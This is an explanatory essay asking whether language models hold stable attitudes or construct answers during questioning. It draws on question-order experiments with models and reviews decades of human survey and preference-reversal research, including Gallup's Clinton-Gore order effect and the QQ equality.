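# Do Language Models Hold Stable Attitudes or Construct Them During Questioning?

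## What it would mean for a model to hold an attitude

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. It can answer questions about whom to hire, which policy to support or what counts as fair, and researchers increasingly use such answers in place of people's survey responses or to describe the model's own values. Describing the model's values this way assumes that it had already formed the evaluation it reports before anyone asked. The model may instead form the evaluation while answering, based on the wording of the question and the text before it.

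A model's answer can depend on the order of the questions, which is one reason to doubt that it holds a stable attitude. In *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality*, Kang (2026) described two applicants for a software engineering job to Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a small open-weight model. Candidate K had strong qualifications and a two-year employment gap. Candidate L had equivalent qualifications and had changed jobs five times in six years. Kang asked two yes-or-no questions, whether K should advance to the interview stage and whether L should, in both orders. The probability of "yes" for K was the same in either position, but for L it was 56 percentage points lower when the question came second. For another pair of questions, about affirmative action programs for racial minorities and for women, reversing the order changed the probability of "yes" by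 no more than about half a percentage point on either question.

Part of the 56-point drop may come from a bias toward one of the answer words. On other items, Kang swapped the letters that stood for the two options, and the swap alone sometimes changed the results a great deal. Kang ran no such check on the hiring pair. The model may still have a view on affirmative action and no settled view on L, but that depends on how it produces its answers and on what "having a view" means.

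### How a model produces an answer

Training produces a fixed set of numbers, usually billions, called the model's weights. When text comes in, the program cuts it into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each one into a list of numbers, which then passes through a stack of layers. Some layers use information from earlier tokens, while others work on each token separately. Finally, as Beckmann and Butlin (2026) describe in *Where is the Mind?*, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the program draws one from that distribution, a step called sampling. The program adds this token to the text and repeats the process.

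The same weights and the same text give the same probabilities, apart from tiny rounding differences, so only the draw is random. For a yes/no question, a researcher can skip the draw and read the two probabilities directly. The figures for K and L come from reading the probabilities this way.

Training has two broad phases. In pre-training, the model learns to predict how documents continue. Since people wrote most of those documents, predicting well requires some model of many different writers and characters. Post-training, which includes instruction tuning, then adjusts the weights so that the program responds as a helpful assistant. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, argue that this second phase mainly refines one character, "the Assistant", and that a reply is a sampled guess at what the Assistant would say next. They are unsure how complete that account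 is. A system prompt, which is a set of instructions placed before the conversation, can make the model respond as a different character, such as a randomly selected adult taking an opinion survey. These characters are called personas, and anyone asking about a model's values has to settle which persona is answering.

This process does not change the model's weights during a conversation. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tells developers that its standard interface is stateless, meaning that each request must include the full history of the conversation. It also tells them that the assistant's earlier turns in that history need not have come from Claude. A newer option keeps the history on Anthropic's servers for a few minutes so that developers don't have to resend it. Information from one conversation carries over to the next only if software copies it into the new text.

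### Stored, constructed, and where either could live

A *stored attitude* is an evaluation that the model has before anyone asks the question and reports in its answer. A *constructed answer* rests on an evaluation that the model forms during questioning from whatever the question and its context bring up. Psychologists first drew this distinction for people. For a language model to have an evaluation before the question, something must persist. That could be the weights, an unwritten state that lasts through a conversation, or the text of the conversation.

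The weights are the obvious place to look for a lasting attitude. Nothing in the model runs between questions, so an attitude that lasts from one conversation to the next can only be a readiness to respond in certain ways. That doesn't by itself disqualify it as an attitude, since an adult can have only a few of their beliefs at the front of the mind at once, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Chalmers separates occurrent attitudes, which are active at a given moment, from dispositional ones, which are mostly inactive. A neural network would encode its occurrent attitudes in its activations.

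Training can deliberately create such a readiness. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) reports models trained in a single setting, a conversation with a counselor, to react as a person with a particular belief would. Across 30 combinations of model and setting, the trained models chose that belief more often than chance. Putting the belief in the prompt, without changing the weights, also shifted choices toward it in all ten models, by 7 to 21 points with the most effective prompt. A shift in answers therefore does not show whether the belief is in the weights or the prompt, but testing the model again without the prompt would.

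The unwritten state consists of intermediate results, called the key-value cache, that a model saves as it processes each token and uses at later tokens. These can hold information that isn't in the text yet, including a plan for what to write. Beckmann and Butlin describe an experiment in which Claude had to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line, about a man and a carrot, ended in "grab it". Claude ended its line with "rabbit", and an internal pattern representing that word was already active at the line break, before Claude began the new line.

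But when a conversation moves to another server, the cache is usually discarded and rebuilt by running the transcript through the same weights. The rebuilt cache is nearly identical and includes the plan for "rabbit." A different model continuing from "His hunger" might well plan another ending. The weights and the text therefore determine everything in an unwritten state. A model whose only randomness comes from sampling the tokens it writes can't pick a secret number on a whim, as a person can, and leave it unwritten.

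In *Written Once, Read Differently*, Armstrong (2026) inserted either "Yes" or "No" in the model's previous turn as its answer to a question, such as whether chess is a sport, and then asked a different question about the same thing, such as whether chess is mainly a hobby. The two conversations differed by one token, and neither included an instruction to be consistent. Across 22 models, the inserted answer shifted the next one, toward agreement for some pairs of questions and away from it for others. The model had not produced the first answer itself, so the shift came from the text of the conversation.

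In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) had two models reason several times about the same case, then drew repeated probability estimates after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the estimates was associated with which piece of reasoning was in the model's context. The estimates concerned facts, such as whether a player in a game was secretly the werewolf. At least for facts, then, part of what looks like a model's opinion depends on the reasoning in a particular conversation. Value judgments may behave differently.

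This is also why philosophers disagree about what would hold the attitude. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers attributes "quasi-beliefs" to entities tied to a conversation thread. Beckmann and Butlin prefer either the model as it runs in a single conversation or a persona, partly because the same weights behave so differently across conversations.

### What each hypothesis predicts

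In their plainest form the two hypotheses disagree about what should happen when a researcher changes the circumstances of a question.

| Change | If the attitude is stored | If the answer is constructed |
|---|---|---|
| Two questions in reverse order | Each answer keeps its probability | Answers move with what the earlier question brought up |
| Same question in other words | No change beyond noise | Change where the new words bring up other considerations |
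| Same choice inside another task, such as a news article or an essay | Same ranking of the options | The ranking shifts with the task |
| A hidden choice ("think of a number from 1 to 10") | One number is fixed, so the chances of "yes" to "is it 1?", "is it 2?" and so on add up to 1 | Each reply only has to sound plausible, and the chances can add up to anything |

The same model can give different results on different rows. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn et al., 2026) presented the same choices in news articles, Reddit posts, school essays and video scripts. The answers of five models varied far more across these formats than across paraphrases, though the broad ordering of outcomes stayed the same. On the last row, *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models* (Huang, Sun et al., 2026) found totals far below 1 for most of the 17 models tested.

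None of the rows is a clean test, because a stored attitude can produce noisy answers and an earlier question can carry information that a sensible respondent should use. In the hiring case, K and L applied for the same job. A respondent with the fixed rule "interview L unless K is already through" would produce the observed pattern, a drop for L and none for K. The order effect (a change in the answers when the questions are swapped) is therefore evidence against a fixed evaluation of L alone, but not against every fixed attitude the model could have about the pair.

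### Dispositions or representations

Even with all the measurements, people could disagree about whether the model holds an attitude, because philosophers have two main accounts of what it means to hold one. They developed these accounts mostly for belief, but the accounts also apply to values.

*The Nature of Belief From a Philosophical Perspective* (Schwitzgebel, 2022) compares two accounts of belief. On the representational account, believing that there is beer in the fridge means having a representation with that content stored in the mind, ready for use in reasoning. On the dispositional account, which Schwitzgebel favors, it means being disposed to act and react as someone with that belief would. For example, a person who believes it would go to the fridge when thirsty, answer "yes" when asked if there is beer, and feel surprised to find the shelf empty. This account leaves open what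 mechanism underlies these dispositions. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) applies a similar account of desire, formulated by the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, to AI agents. On that account, wanting something means being disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true.

If attitudes are patterns of disposition, they come in degrees, as extraversion does. Schwitzgebel mentions a person who would say that a road runs north-south if asked one way and east-west if asked another. A representationalist will tend to say that this person has stored two contradictory beliefs. A dispositionalist says that the person is somewhere between believing and not believing. Qwen's answers about L can be described in the same two ways. On the dispositional account, questionnaires also seem to be weak evidence about values, since they record what respondents say but not what they do. A single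 yes/no answer from a model samples only one of a great many dispositions.

Representationalists reply that a pattern of dispositions explains nothing. In *Against dispositionalism*, Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2018) hold that beliefs are relations to structured mental representations, and that when a belief leads to an action, the representation causes it. Schwitzgebel compares this to insisting that extraverts must have an internal switch set to "E". But in a 2016 blog post, *dispositionalism vs representationalism*, he wrote that if science ever found the exact structure a person has when believing that their daughter is at school, "That day, I abandon dispositionalism." This concession puts his view at little risk from research on human brains, but at more risk from research on language models, because a researcher with access to the weights can record and change every activation.

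The accounts can lead to different conclusions about the same model. Smolin and Wilder gave a range of models 16 differently framed prompts about each of several hundred cases, asking for probability estimates, bets, and decisions with stated penalties for each kind of error. From some of a model's responses to each case, they inferred a single number, its degree of belief, and used that number to predict the rest. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked the held-out responses correctly 80 to 95 percent of the time. This gives a dispositionalist most of what they need to attribute beliefs to those models, but a representationalist needs evidence about the models' internal states, on which Smolin and Wilder take no position.

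Representationalists and dispositionalists divide the other way round when a model's actions don't match its reports. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), a study of models navigating a grid of squares, describes three illustrative failures in which the model correctly reported a wall in its chosen direction and walked into it anyway. A representationalist can say that the model had the belief but failed to use it. A dispositionalist who, like Schwitzgebel, thinks believing includes acting accordingly would say that the model only partly believed the wall was there.

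The two accounts differ less once representationalists say what a representation must do to count as a belief. According to *Are language models rational?* (2024), carrying information is not enough, since not every representational state is a belief. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) ask whether internal representations can be beliefs if they do not stably guide behavior across prompts. If they cannot, stability across contexts matters on both accounts, and representationalists also require an internal cause.

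### The same answer, built every time

The choice between "stored" and "constructed" leaves out answers that are constructed each time but always come out the same. Most people have no stored answer to 17 times 24, but they get 408 every time if they work it out carefully. Similarly, a model could contain no evaluation of affirmative action for women, only a procedure that arrives at one from the same ingredients whenever the question appears. Its answers would be constructed in the full sense of the definition and would still pass the tests of reordering and rewording. A dispositionalist would readily call this a stable attitude, but a representationalist would ask whether anything with that content existed before the question.

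High confidence does not show that a model holds a stable attitude either. In 17 of Kang's 18 question pairs, most of the probabilities were above 99 percent for one answer or the other. Yet in one of those pairs, reversing the order of the questions raised the probability of a "yes" to one of them by 99 percentage points. Anyone who had asked the questions a thousand times in only one order would have gotten nearly the same answers every time and could have mistaken them for firm attitudes. Because the weights and the text are the same each time, repeating a prompt measures only how extreme the model's probabilities are.

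The steady answers on affirmative action fit both readings for the same reason. Reversing two questions is only one of many ways to change the context, and a procedure unaffected by question order might still depend on the task, the persona or the wording.

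## Stored and constructed attitudes in people

Survey researchers encountered this problem in people long before anyone questioned language models. Respondents answered readily and seemed to be reporting opinions they already held, but many of their answers changed when interviewers later asked the same questions again.

### Answers without opinions

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse analyzed interviews in which the same Americans had answered the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical question, only about 65% of people took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Public opinion as a whole had barely moved, so any real changes of mind would have had to cancel out almost exactly. Answers given four years apart also matched about as well as answers given two years apart, although they should have matched less well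 if people were gradually changing their views.

Converse concluded that many respondents had no opinion and picked an answer to be polite or to avoid looking ignorant. Researchers call such answers *non-attitudes*. In Converse's "black-and-white" model, some people hold a fixed opinion and everyone else answers at random. The model implies that anyone who switched sides between the first two interviews was guessing, so their third answer should be unrelated to the earlier ones. This prediction was almost exactly right for a question about government and private business in housing and electric power. *Nonattitudes* (Smith, 1981), a review of this research, reports estimates as high as 80 percent for the share of people with no real position.

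Christopher Achen reanalyzed the same interviews in 1975 and concluded that "measurement error is primarily a fault of the instruments not the respondents" (quoted in Smith). On this view, people have steady opinions that vague questions measure poorly.

Three interviews can't easily show whether people change their answers because they have no fixed opinion or because the question is vague. Suppose a question has two sides, and 30 percent of people hold a fixed opinion, half of them on each side, while the other 70 percent toss a coin every time. Then 65 percent will give the same answer in the first two interviews, and 47.5 percent will give the same answer in all three. The shares will be the same if everyone has a fixed opinion, again evenly divided, but a vague question records it correctly only about 77 percent of the time. A fourth interview, which Converse didn't have, would begin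 to separate the two populations, since 39 percent of the first and 36 percent of the second would give the same answer all four times.

Other evidence shows that at least some people answer survey questions with little or no opinion on the subject. In a 1978 experiment that Smith describes, 4.7 percent of respondents said "don't know" when asked to place themselves on a scale from liberal to conservative. When the question offered "don't know" as an option, 22.4 percent chose it. In an older survey, between 14 and 47 percent of the people who could not define a term in a question gave an opinion on it anyway. Converse also found that people who had brought up an issue unprompted answered questions about it much more consistently, which suggests that question wording was not the only cause of inconsistent answers. Smith thinks that both sides made their distinctions too sharp, and that answers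 range from those with no opinion behind them, through weak or confused views, to firm opinions.

### Reasons at the top of the head

Zaller and Feldman (1992) reject both explanations in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*. They assume that most people hold opposing *considerations*, or reasons for favoring one side over the other, on most issues. A question brings some of these to mind, especially any that recent events or earlier questions have made prominent, and the person answers from that sample. One of their examples is a man whom the political scientist Jennifer Hochschild interviewed at length about whether the government should guarantee incomes. He thought that the rich mostly didn't deserve their money, but he was also angry at "welfare cheats", and he had no settled answer for a survey to record.

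This account also explains why people's answers change between interviews. In interviews six months apart in 1980, about half of respondents gave the same answer both times on relations with Russia, and the same was true for government services. Roughly 30 percent would have matched by chance. If 77 percent of a person's considerations favor one side and they answer from a single one drawn at random, they will change sides as often as someone with a fixed opinion who is answering a bad questionnaire.

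The psychologists Roger Tourangeau and Kenneth Rasinski divide answering an attitude question into four steps. People decide what the question is about, search their memory for relevant thoughts, combine those thoughts into an attitude, and fit that attitude to the available options. Context can affect every step. For instance, answers about abortion depend on whether the preceding questions were about religion or women's rights. A person with a stored attitude could retrieve it whole and skip the combining, but would still have to interpret the question and choose an option, so their answer could change even if their attitude did not.

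Query theory, which Eric Johnson, Gerald Häubl and Anat Keinan proposed in 2007, adds that the order of the search matters. People ask themselves questions one at a time, such as why they would want to own an object and why they wouldn't. The earlier question brings up more reasons, and those reasons can make later ones harder to think of. The researchers first used the theory to explain why people ask more for something they own than they would pay to buy it. They proposed that this happens because sellers start with the object's good points and buyers with its drawbacks. When experimenters had people consider the reasons in the opposite order, the gap shrank or disappeared. This is better evidence for construction than instability alone, because changing the supposed process also changed the price.

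Direct tests of the sampling account have given mixed results. In *Experimental Tests of the Question-Answering Model of the Mass Survey Response*, Zaller (1990) varied how questions framed policy issues, and support for the policies shifted in two of the four areas tested. Including a frame should also have made answers more stable, by bringing the same reasons to mind each time, but the evidence for this was modest.

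Ansolabehere, Rodden and Snyder (2008) strengthened the measurement-error reply in *The Strength of Issues* by averaging many questions on one broad subject, such as government involvement in the economy. They concluded that voters' preferences had looked incoherent and unstable because single questions measure them with error. Suppose that answers to one question correlate at *r* between two interviews, and that every question measures the same attitude with independent errors. The averages of *n* questions then correlate at *nr* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*), so a correlation of 0.4 for single questions becomes 0.87 for averages of ten.

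This result makes it hard to treat every unstable answer as a non-attitude. It is a much weaker objection to Zaller and Feldman's account, because ten questions also draw ten samples from a person's considerations, and the average of those samples approaches the overall balance. That balance can be steady even if the person has never added up the considerations.

### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

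Random error can explain why someone answers the same question differently on two occasions. It has more trouble when two ways of asking disagree in a predictable direction. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, had people choose between two bets and later put a price on each. One pair was:

- **Safe bet:** a 99 percent chance of winning $4 and a 1 percent chance of losing $1.
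- **Long shot:** a 33 percent chance of winning $16 and a 67 percent chance of losing $2.

On average the safe bet pays 0.99 × $4 − 0.01 × $1 = $3.95, and the long shot pays 0.33 × $16 − 0.67 × $2 = $3.94. If people consult one stored ranking, they should set the higher price on the bet they chose.

In the first experiment, 173 students imagined that they owned a ticket for each bet and named the lowest price they would sell it for. Across six such pairs, they chose the safe bet 51 percent of the time but set a higher price on the long shot 88 percent of the time. In 42.5 percent of cases, a student chose the safe bet but priced the long shot higher. In only 3 percent did a student choose the long shot but price the safe bet higher.

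Knowing which bet students chose was little help in predicting which bet they would price higher. Students who chose the safe bet priced the long shot higher 83 percent of the time, compared with 94 percent for students who chose the long shot. Students rated the strength of their preferences at about 3 on a four-point scale, and just as high when their choices and prices disagreed, so they weren't indifferent between the bets.

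People can also repeat the same preference reversal consistently. In an interview transcript from Lichtenstein and Slovic, a student chose a safe bet over a long shot three times out of three. He priced the safe bet at 400 points each time but priced the long shot higher, at 500, 650 and 550. Someone who saw only his choices, or only his prices, would have concluded that he had a stable preference.

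The finding has held up well. Reversals were somewhat less common, at 32 percent of cases, when 14 students played the bets for real money after careful instruction. Lichtenstein and Slovic, in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, found them again among customers of a Las Vegas casino. In 1979 the economists David Grether and Charles Plott ran experiments hoping to show that the effect did not matter for economics. They designed the experiments around thirteen possible objections, including that the earlier experimenters had been psychologists, but the reversals remained.

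Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference* (1995), traces most preference reversals, in which people choose one bet but put a higher price on another, to the way people set prices. A price is an amount of money, so people start from the amount they could win and adjust downward, usually by too little. When they choose between bets, they have no such starting point and give more weight to the chance of winning. If this is right, prizes that aren't money should cause fewer reversals. When researchers offered prizes such as a week's pass to the local movie theaters, the rate of reversals fell from 41 to 24 percent.

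The problem also occurs outside gambling. In one study Slovic describes, 67 percent of people choosing between two highway safety programs picked the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other people saw the same two programs with one figure missing and filled in the value that would make the programs equally attractive. Their figures implied that only 4 percent would have chosen the program that saved more lives.

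Slovic compares choosing and pricing to weighing two objects with a pan balance and a sliding scale. Both scales rank the objects the same way because the objects have a weight before anyone measures them. The corresponding requirement for preferences, called *procedure invariance*, is that equivalent ways of asking should give the same order. Nothing in these experiments singles out choices as the true measure, though a defender of stored preferences could argue that choices reveal the true ranking and prices measure it badly.

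Plott later offered a different defense. He argued that people discover their preferences through practice and feedback, so their first answers to an unfamiliar problem are poor evidence of what they want. Some results support this. Slovic reports that two teams finally eliminated preference reversals in experimental markets by using repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. But people learn to be consistent under such penalties whether or not they had a preference to discover.

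### Orderly prices from an arbitrary start

In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec showed how consistency can arise without a stored value. They presented 55 business students with six products that had an average retail price of about $70. For each product, students wrote down whether they would buy it for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then the most they would pay. Either answer could be binding, so the students had a reason to take both seriously.

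The digits are effectively random and say nothing about a keyboard or a bottle of wine. Yet students with high numbers offered far more. These are the average offers from the fifth of students with the lowest numbers and the fifth with the highest:

| Product | Lowest numbers | Highest numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Cordless trackball | $8.64 | $26.18 |
| Cordless keyboard | $16.09 | $55.64 |
| Average wine | $8.64 | $27.91 |
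| Rare wine | $11.73 | $37.55 |
| Design book | $12.82 | $30.00 |
| Belgian chocolates | $9.55 | $20.64 |

The prices within each column are in a sensible order. The vast majority of students valued the keyboard more than the trackball and the better wine more than the ordinary one.

Ariely and colleagues suggest that people begin with a broad range of acceptable prices and that an irrelevant number can determine which price in that range they choose. This first decision then limits later ones. Someone who has agreed to pay $25 for an ordinary wine could hardly justify offering only $15 for a better one.

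To rule out the possibility that the students just didn't know enough about the products, the researchers had 132 other students listen to an unpleasant high-pitched sound and say how much money they would need to hear it again. Before naming a price, some answered a hypothetical question about hearing it again for 10 cents and others for 50 cents. The 10-cent group asked for about 40 cents on average and the 50-cent group for about 60. Both groups wanted more for longer sounds, with averages of 28, 49 and 66 cents for 10, 30 and 60 seconds, but the overall level of their prices depended on a number the experimenters had made up.

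With ten times as much money at stake and much longer sounds, the order of the questions had a large effect on the prices students asked for. Students who priced a 100-second sound first asked for $3.78, and students who priced a 600-second sound first asked for $5.16, only $1.38 more for a sound six times as long. Each group then adjusted from its first price. By the last question, the students who had started with the 100-second sound wanted $7.15 for the 600-second one, and those who had started with the 600-second sound wanted $2.01 for the 100-second one.

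The first number also influenced answers more than later ones did. In another experiment, students saw hypothetical prices of 10, 50 and 90 cents, in rising or falling order, each paired with a different unpleasant sound. The group that started at 90 cents asked for an average of 63 cents for the last sound, although it had just seen the 10-cent price. The group that started at 10 cents asked for only 45 cents, although it had just seen the 90-cent price. If people had treated the prices as information about the sounds, the order should not have mattered.

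These experiments also bear on Plott's defense. Nine rounds of hearing and pricing the sound did not make the 10-cent and 50-cent groups' prices converge. In a version with auctions, bidders in the same group converged on a common price, but prices still differed between groups that had started from different numbers. Winners earned an average of 8 cents per sound in the low groups and 59 cents in the high groups. Experience brought people's prices closer to those of their own group without leading them to a shared underlying value. However, the nine rounds took less than half an hour, and years of buying groceries may have a greater effect.

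The marketing researcher Itamar Simonson objected in 2008 that research on construction neglects *inherent* preferences, which are dispositions to like or dislike things, sometimes before a person has tried them. One of Ariely and colleagues' results fits this objection. After pricing the sounds, students ranked five minutes of the noise among ten other annoyances, such as missing a bus or finding that the milk had spoiled. The numbers that had influenced their prices had no detectable effect on the ranking. The students apparently knew how unpleasant the noise was, even though they had no settled idea of what price to put on it.

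Economists often infer preferences from consistent choices. For example, someone who prefers A to B and B to C should also prefer A to C. People can pass this check by consulting a fixed set of values, or by remembering their earlier choices and trying to stay consistent with them, whatever the first choice was based on. Passing therefore doesn't show which they did. The same caution applies to claims that language models have coherent utilities. A model that answers each question in a fresh conversation has no earlier answers to stay consistent with, but it could still build every answer from the same arbitrary starting point.

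### Three reasons for an unstable answer

Human inconsistency also matters for how developers train models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate or compare a model's replies, and developers train the model to produce replies that people rate highly. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, ask whether those ratings express preferences at all. They looked at 44 cases in which someone had rated exactly the same exchange more than once and changed the score by at least 15 points out of 100. They sorted nearly all of these cases into three kinds:

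- **No attitude (25 cases).** One person rated a chatbot's greeting in reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. There was little in it to have a preference about.
- **A constructed preference (14 cases).** One person gave a neutral reply to a question about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 one time and 54 another. The reply could seem balanced or evasive, and either is a real reason for a rating.
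- **A measurement artifact (4 cases).** A chatbot had merely repeated the user's message, and the same person rated this 47 and 1. The 47 probably means that the person hadn't read it carefully.

The one remaining case looked like a genuine view that had not yet settled.

Missing attitudes, constructed preferences and artifacts need different remedies. If someone has no attitude, asking again only collects more noise. A constructed preference is informative, because a person who picks A over B in 75 percent of contexts has a weak preference for A, and the variation shows which considerations matter to them. An artifact requires a better question or a more attentive rater.

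The counts are less trustworthy. They cover only inconsistent ratings, so they don't show how common non-attitudes are among ratings in general. Sorting them also required judgment about the content. Ghafouri and colleagues report that every inconsistent rating of generic content was a non-attitude, but they had defined non-attitudes largely by whether the content gave people anything to have a preference about.

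Ghafouri and colleagues' categories can be hard to apply even when a person's ratings differ sharply. One person rated two requests for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor's controls at 100 and 0 for harmfulness, although the requests differed mainly in their technical wording. They call this a constructed preference, but the person might equally have not understood one of the requests, which would make the difference an artifact.

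### What would count as a stored attitude

None of this research implies that people construct all their attitudes. In Converse's interviews, loyalty to a political party was far steadier than any opinion on policy. In *Belief systems today*, Kinder (2006) looks back at the research that followed Converse and argues that attitudes held with conviction deserve at least as much study as non-attitudes.

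Ghafouri and colleagues draw on earlier survey research to list four signs of a genuine preference: it stays the same over time, holds when the question is reworded without changing its meaning, predicts what the person chooses, and fits with their related attitudes. An answer can show some of these signs without a stored evaluation behind it. The student with the repeatable reversal was consistent over time, and the bidders who started from their social security numbers gave prices that were consistent with one another. A person can also be consistent about something other than what the researcher had in mind. For example, two raters may both give very steady ratings of helpfulness even though one always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" and the other takes it to mean "emotionally supportive".

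The experiments on bets and prices therefore add two stricter requirements. People should rank the options in the same order whether they choose between them, price them or rate them. An arbitrary number or an irrelevant earlier question also should not shift their later answers, and a shift fails this requirement even if those answers remain consistent with one another. An evaluation that met all of these conditions and predicted behavior would be a strong candidate for a stored attitude, although one constructed from a steady enough balance of considerations could meet them too.

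## Question-order effects and the tests a fixed answer must pass

Pollsters can check whether an earlier question shifts a later answer by asking half of their respondents two questions in one order and the other half in the reverse order. Gallup did this on September 6 and 7, 1997, when it asked 1,002 Americans whether they generally thought President Bill Clinton was honest and trustworthy, and the same about Vice President Al Gore. When the Clinton question came first, 50 percent said yes for Clinton and 60 percent for Gore. When the Gore question came first, 68 percent said yes for Gore and 57 percent for Clinton. Gore's lead was therefore 18 points in first answers but only 3 points in second answers.

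Each of these percentages is a marginal, meaning the share of "yes" answers to one question, whatever people said to the other. The joint answer distribution contains more information, because it shows how many people gave each pair of answers. Wang and Busemeyer (2013), in *A Quantum Question Order Model Supported by Empirical Tests*, report it for both orders:

| Pair of answers | Clinton first (447 people) | Gore first (432 people) |
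|---|---|---|
| Yes to both | 48.99% | 56.25% |
| Yes to Clinton, no to Gore | 4.47% | 2.55% |
| No to Clinton, yes to Gore | 17.67% | 19.91% |
| No to both | 28.86% | 21.30% |

The table leaves out 62 people in each group who did not give a yes-or-no answer to both questions, so its marginals differ from the percentages Gallup published. In the table, Clinton's "yes" share is 53.5 percent when his question comes first and 58.8 percent when it comes second. Gore's is 76.2 percent when his question comes first and 66.7 percent when it comes second.

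Nearly all of the change was among people who gave the same answer about both men. "Yes" to both was 7 percentage points more common when Gore came first, and "no" to both was almost 8 points less common. The share of people who gave different answers about the two men was nearly the same in both orders, at 22.1 and 22.5 percent. This regularity is known as the quantum question (QQ) equality.

### Four kinds of order effect

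In *Measuring New Types of Question-Order Effects* (2002), the survey researcher David Moore distinguished four kinds of order effect by how the share of "yes" answers to each question changes when it comes second instead of first. His examples are all Gallup polls. The percentages below come from Wang and Busemeyer and again cover only people who answered both questions.

| Type | When each question comes second | Example | Change in "yes" |
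|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | The gap between the two shrinks | Are Clinton and Gore honest? (1997) | Clinton 53 to 59%, Gore 76 to 67% |
| Contrast | The gap grows | Are Newt Gingrich and Bob Dole honest? (1995) | Gingrich 48 to 41%, Dole 69 to 71% |
| Additive | Both shares rise | Do many or almost all white people dislike black people, and the reverse? (1996) | White people 42 to 54%, black people 46 to 56% |
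| Subtractive | Both shares fall | Should Pete Rose and Shoeless Joe Jackson be eligible for baseball's Hall of Fame? (1999) | Rose 66 to 54%, Jackson 48 to 36% |

No single simple habit could cause all four effects. A tendency to repeat the first answer, for example, would explain why Clinton's and Gore's ratings moved closer together, but not why Gingrich's and Dole's moved apart.

### What fixed answers imply

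Suppose that every respondent has a fixed answer to each question before the interview, and that hearing and answering one question does nothing to the other answer. The population then contains four kinds of people, one for each row of the Clinton–Gore table. Write π(*a*, *b*) for the share whose answer is *a* for Clinton and *b* for Gore. If chance decides who gets which order, both groups contain about the same share of each kind. Those people give the same two answers whichever question comes first, so for every *a* and *b*:

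P(Clinton *a*, then Gore *b*) = π(*a*, *b*) = P(Gore *b*, then Clinton *a*)

Each row of the table should therefore show the same percentage in both columns, apart from sampling error. This holds however the two answers are correlated, even if people who trust Clinton are much more likely to trust Gore.

A chi-square test, which compares all four rows at once, gives 10.1 with 3 degrees of freedom for the Clinton–Gore table. If everyone's answers were fixed and undisturbed, a mismatch at least this large would occur in about 2 percent of such polls. That is fairly good evidence against the condition, though the test treats Gallup's respondents as a simple random sample. The 1996 poll on racial hostility provides much stronger evidence. In that poll, 1.7 percent of people attributed widespread dislike to white people but not to black people when the question about white people came first, compared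 with 13.8 percent when it came second.

Comparing only the marginals can miss a failure. For example, half of the respondents could say yes to each question in both orders, while everyone gives the same answer to both questions in one order and different answers in the other. The marginals would all be 50 percent, but every entry in the joint table would change.

Passing the test is weak evidence of stored attitudes, because people with no opinions can pass it too. Converse's random answerers would pass, and so would Zaller and Feldman's respondents if the first question didn't change which considerations came to mind for the second. The test detects whether one question influences the answer to another, but answers can be unstable for other reasons.

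### Exchangeability

The same idea applies to longer series. A series of results is *exchangeable* if its probability does not depend on the order of the results. For tosses of a coin with an unknown bias, heads-heads-tails is exactly as likely as tails-heads-heads. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that any endless exchangeable series has the same probabilities as a process with two stages. First, chance picks a hidden value θ, such as the bias of the coin. Then θ alone determines the probabilities of each result, independently of the others:

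P(*z*₁, …, *z*ₙ) = ∫ P(*z*₁ | θ) × … × P(*z*ₙ | θ) π(θ) dθ

Here π(θ) is the probability distribution of the hidden value. The theorem concerns many results of the same kind, such as coin tosses or patients' outcomes in a trial. The condition on the Gallup table is related but more limited, since that table has only two questions and they are about different people.

θ may exist only in the mathematics, not as a stored attitude. Suppose an urn holds one red ball and one white ball, and someone repeatedly draws a ball and puts it back with another of the same color. Every draw changes the contents of the urn, so it has no fixed proportion of red for the draws to reveal. Yet the order of the colors doesn't affect the probability of a sequence. Red-red-white has probability 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12, and white-red-red has probability 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4 = 1/12. A respondent whose opinion formed this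 way during the interview, with each answer making the same answer more likely next time, would pass every test of exchangeability.

### What a failure rules out

When the rows don't match, at least one of the assumptions behind the condition is wrong. People may not have had fixed answers, which is the explanation Wang and Busemeyer favor. They expect order effects mainly for new or unusual pairs of questions, where people must construct at least part of an answer on the spot and the first question supplies some of the context. Someone who has often thought about the two subjects together should show a smaller effect.

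But people with fixed opinions can also report them differently after answering another question. Suppose 7 percent of Gallup's respondents privately trusted Gore and distrusted Clinton, but repeated their first answer to seem consistent. They would say "no" twice when Clinton came first and "yes" twice when Gore came first. This would reproduce most of the change in the table, even if every respondent had a stored attitude toward both men.

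Respondents can also draw conclusions from the earlier question. *Contrast effects and subtraction in part-whole questions* describes telephone interviews with 913 adults in Oregon and 786 in Idaho, whose answers about the state's economy differed when a similar question about their local economy came first. They may have subtracted the local economy from their answer, assuming that the interviewer now wanted to hear about the rest of the state. An earlier question can also remind people to be even-handed. Someone who has just said that another country should admit American reporters may feel obliged to say that the United States should admit that country's reporters. *Generalization of classic question order effects across cultures* (2020) tested for subtraction and even-handedness in surveys of 25,640 people in 12 countries, found that both occur, and proposed conditions that each requires.

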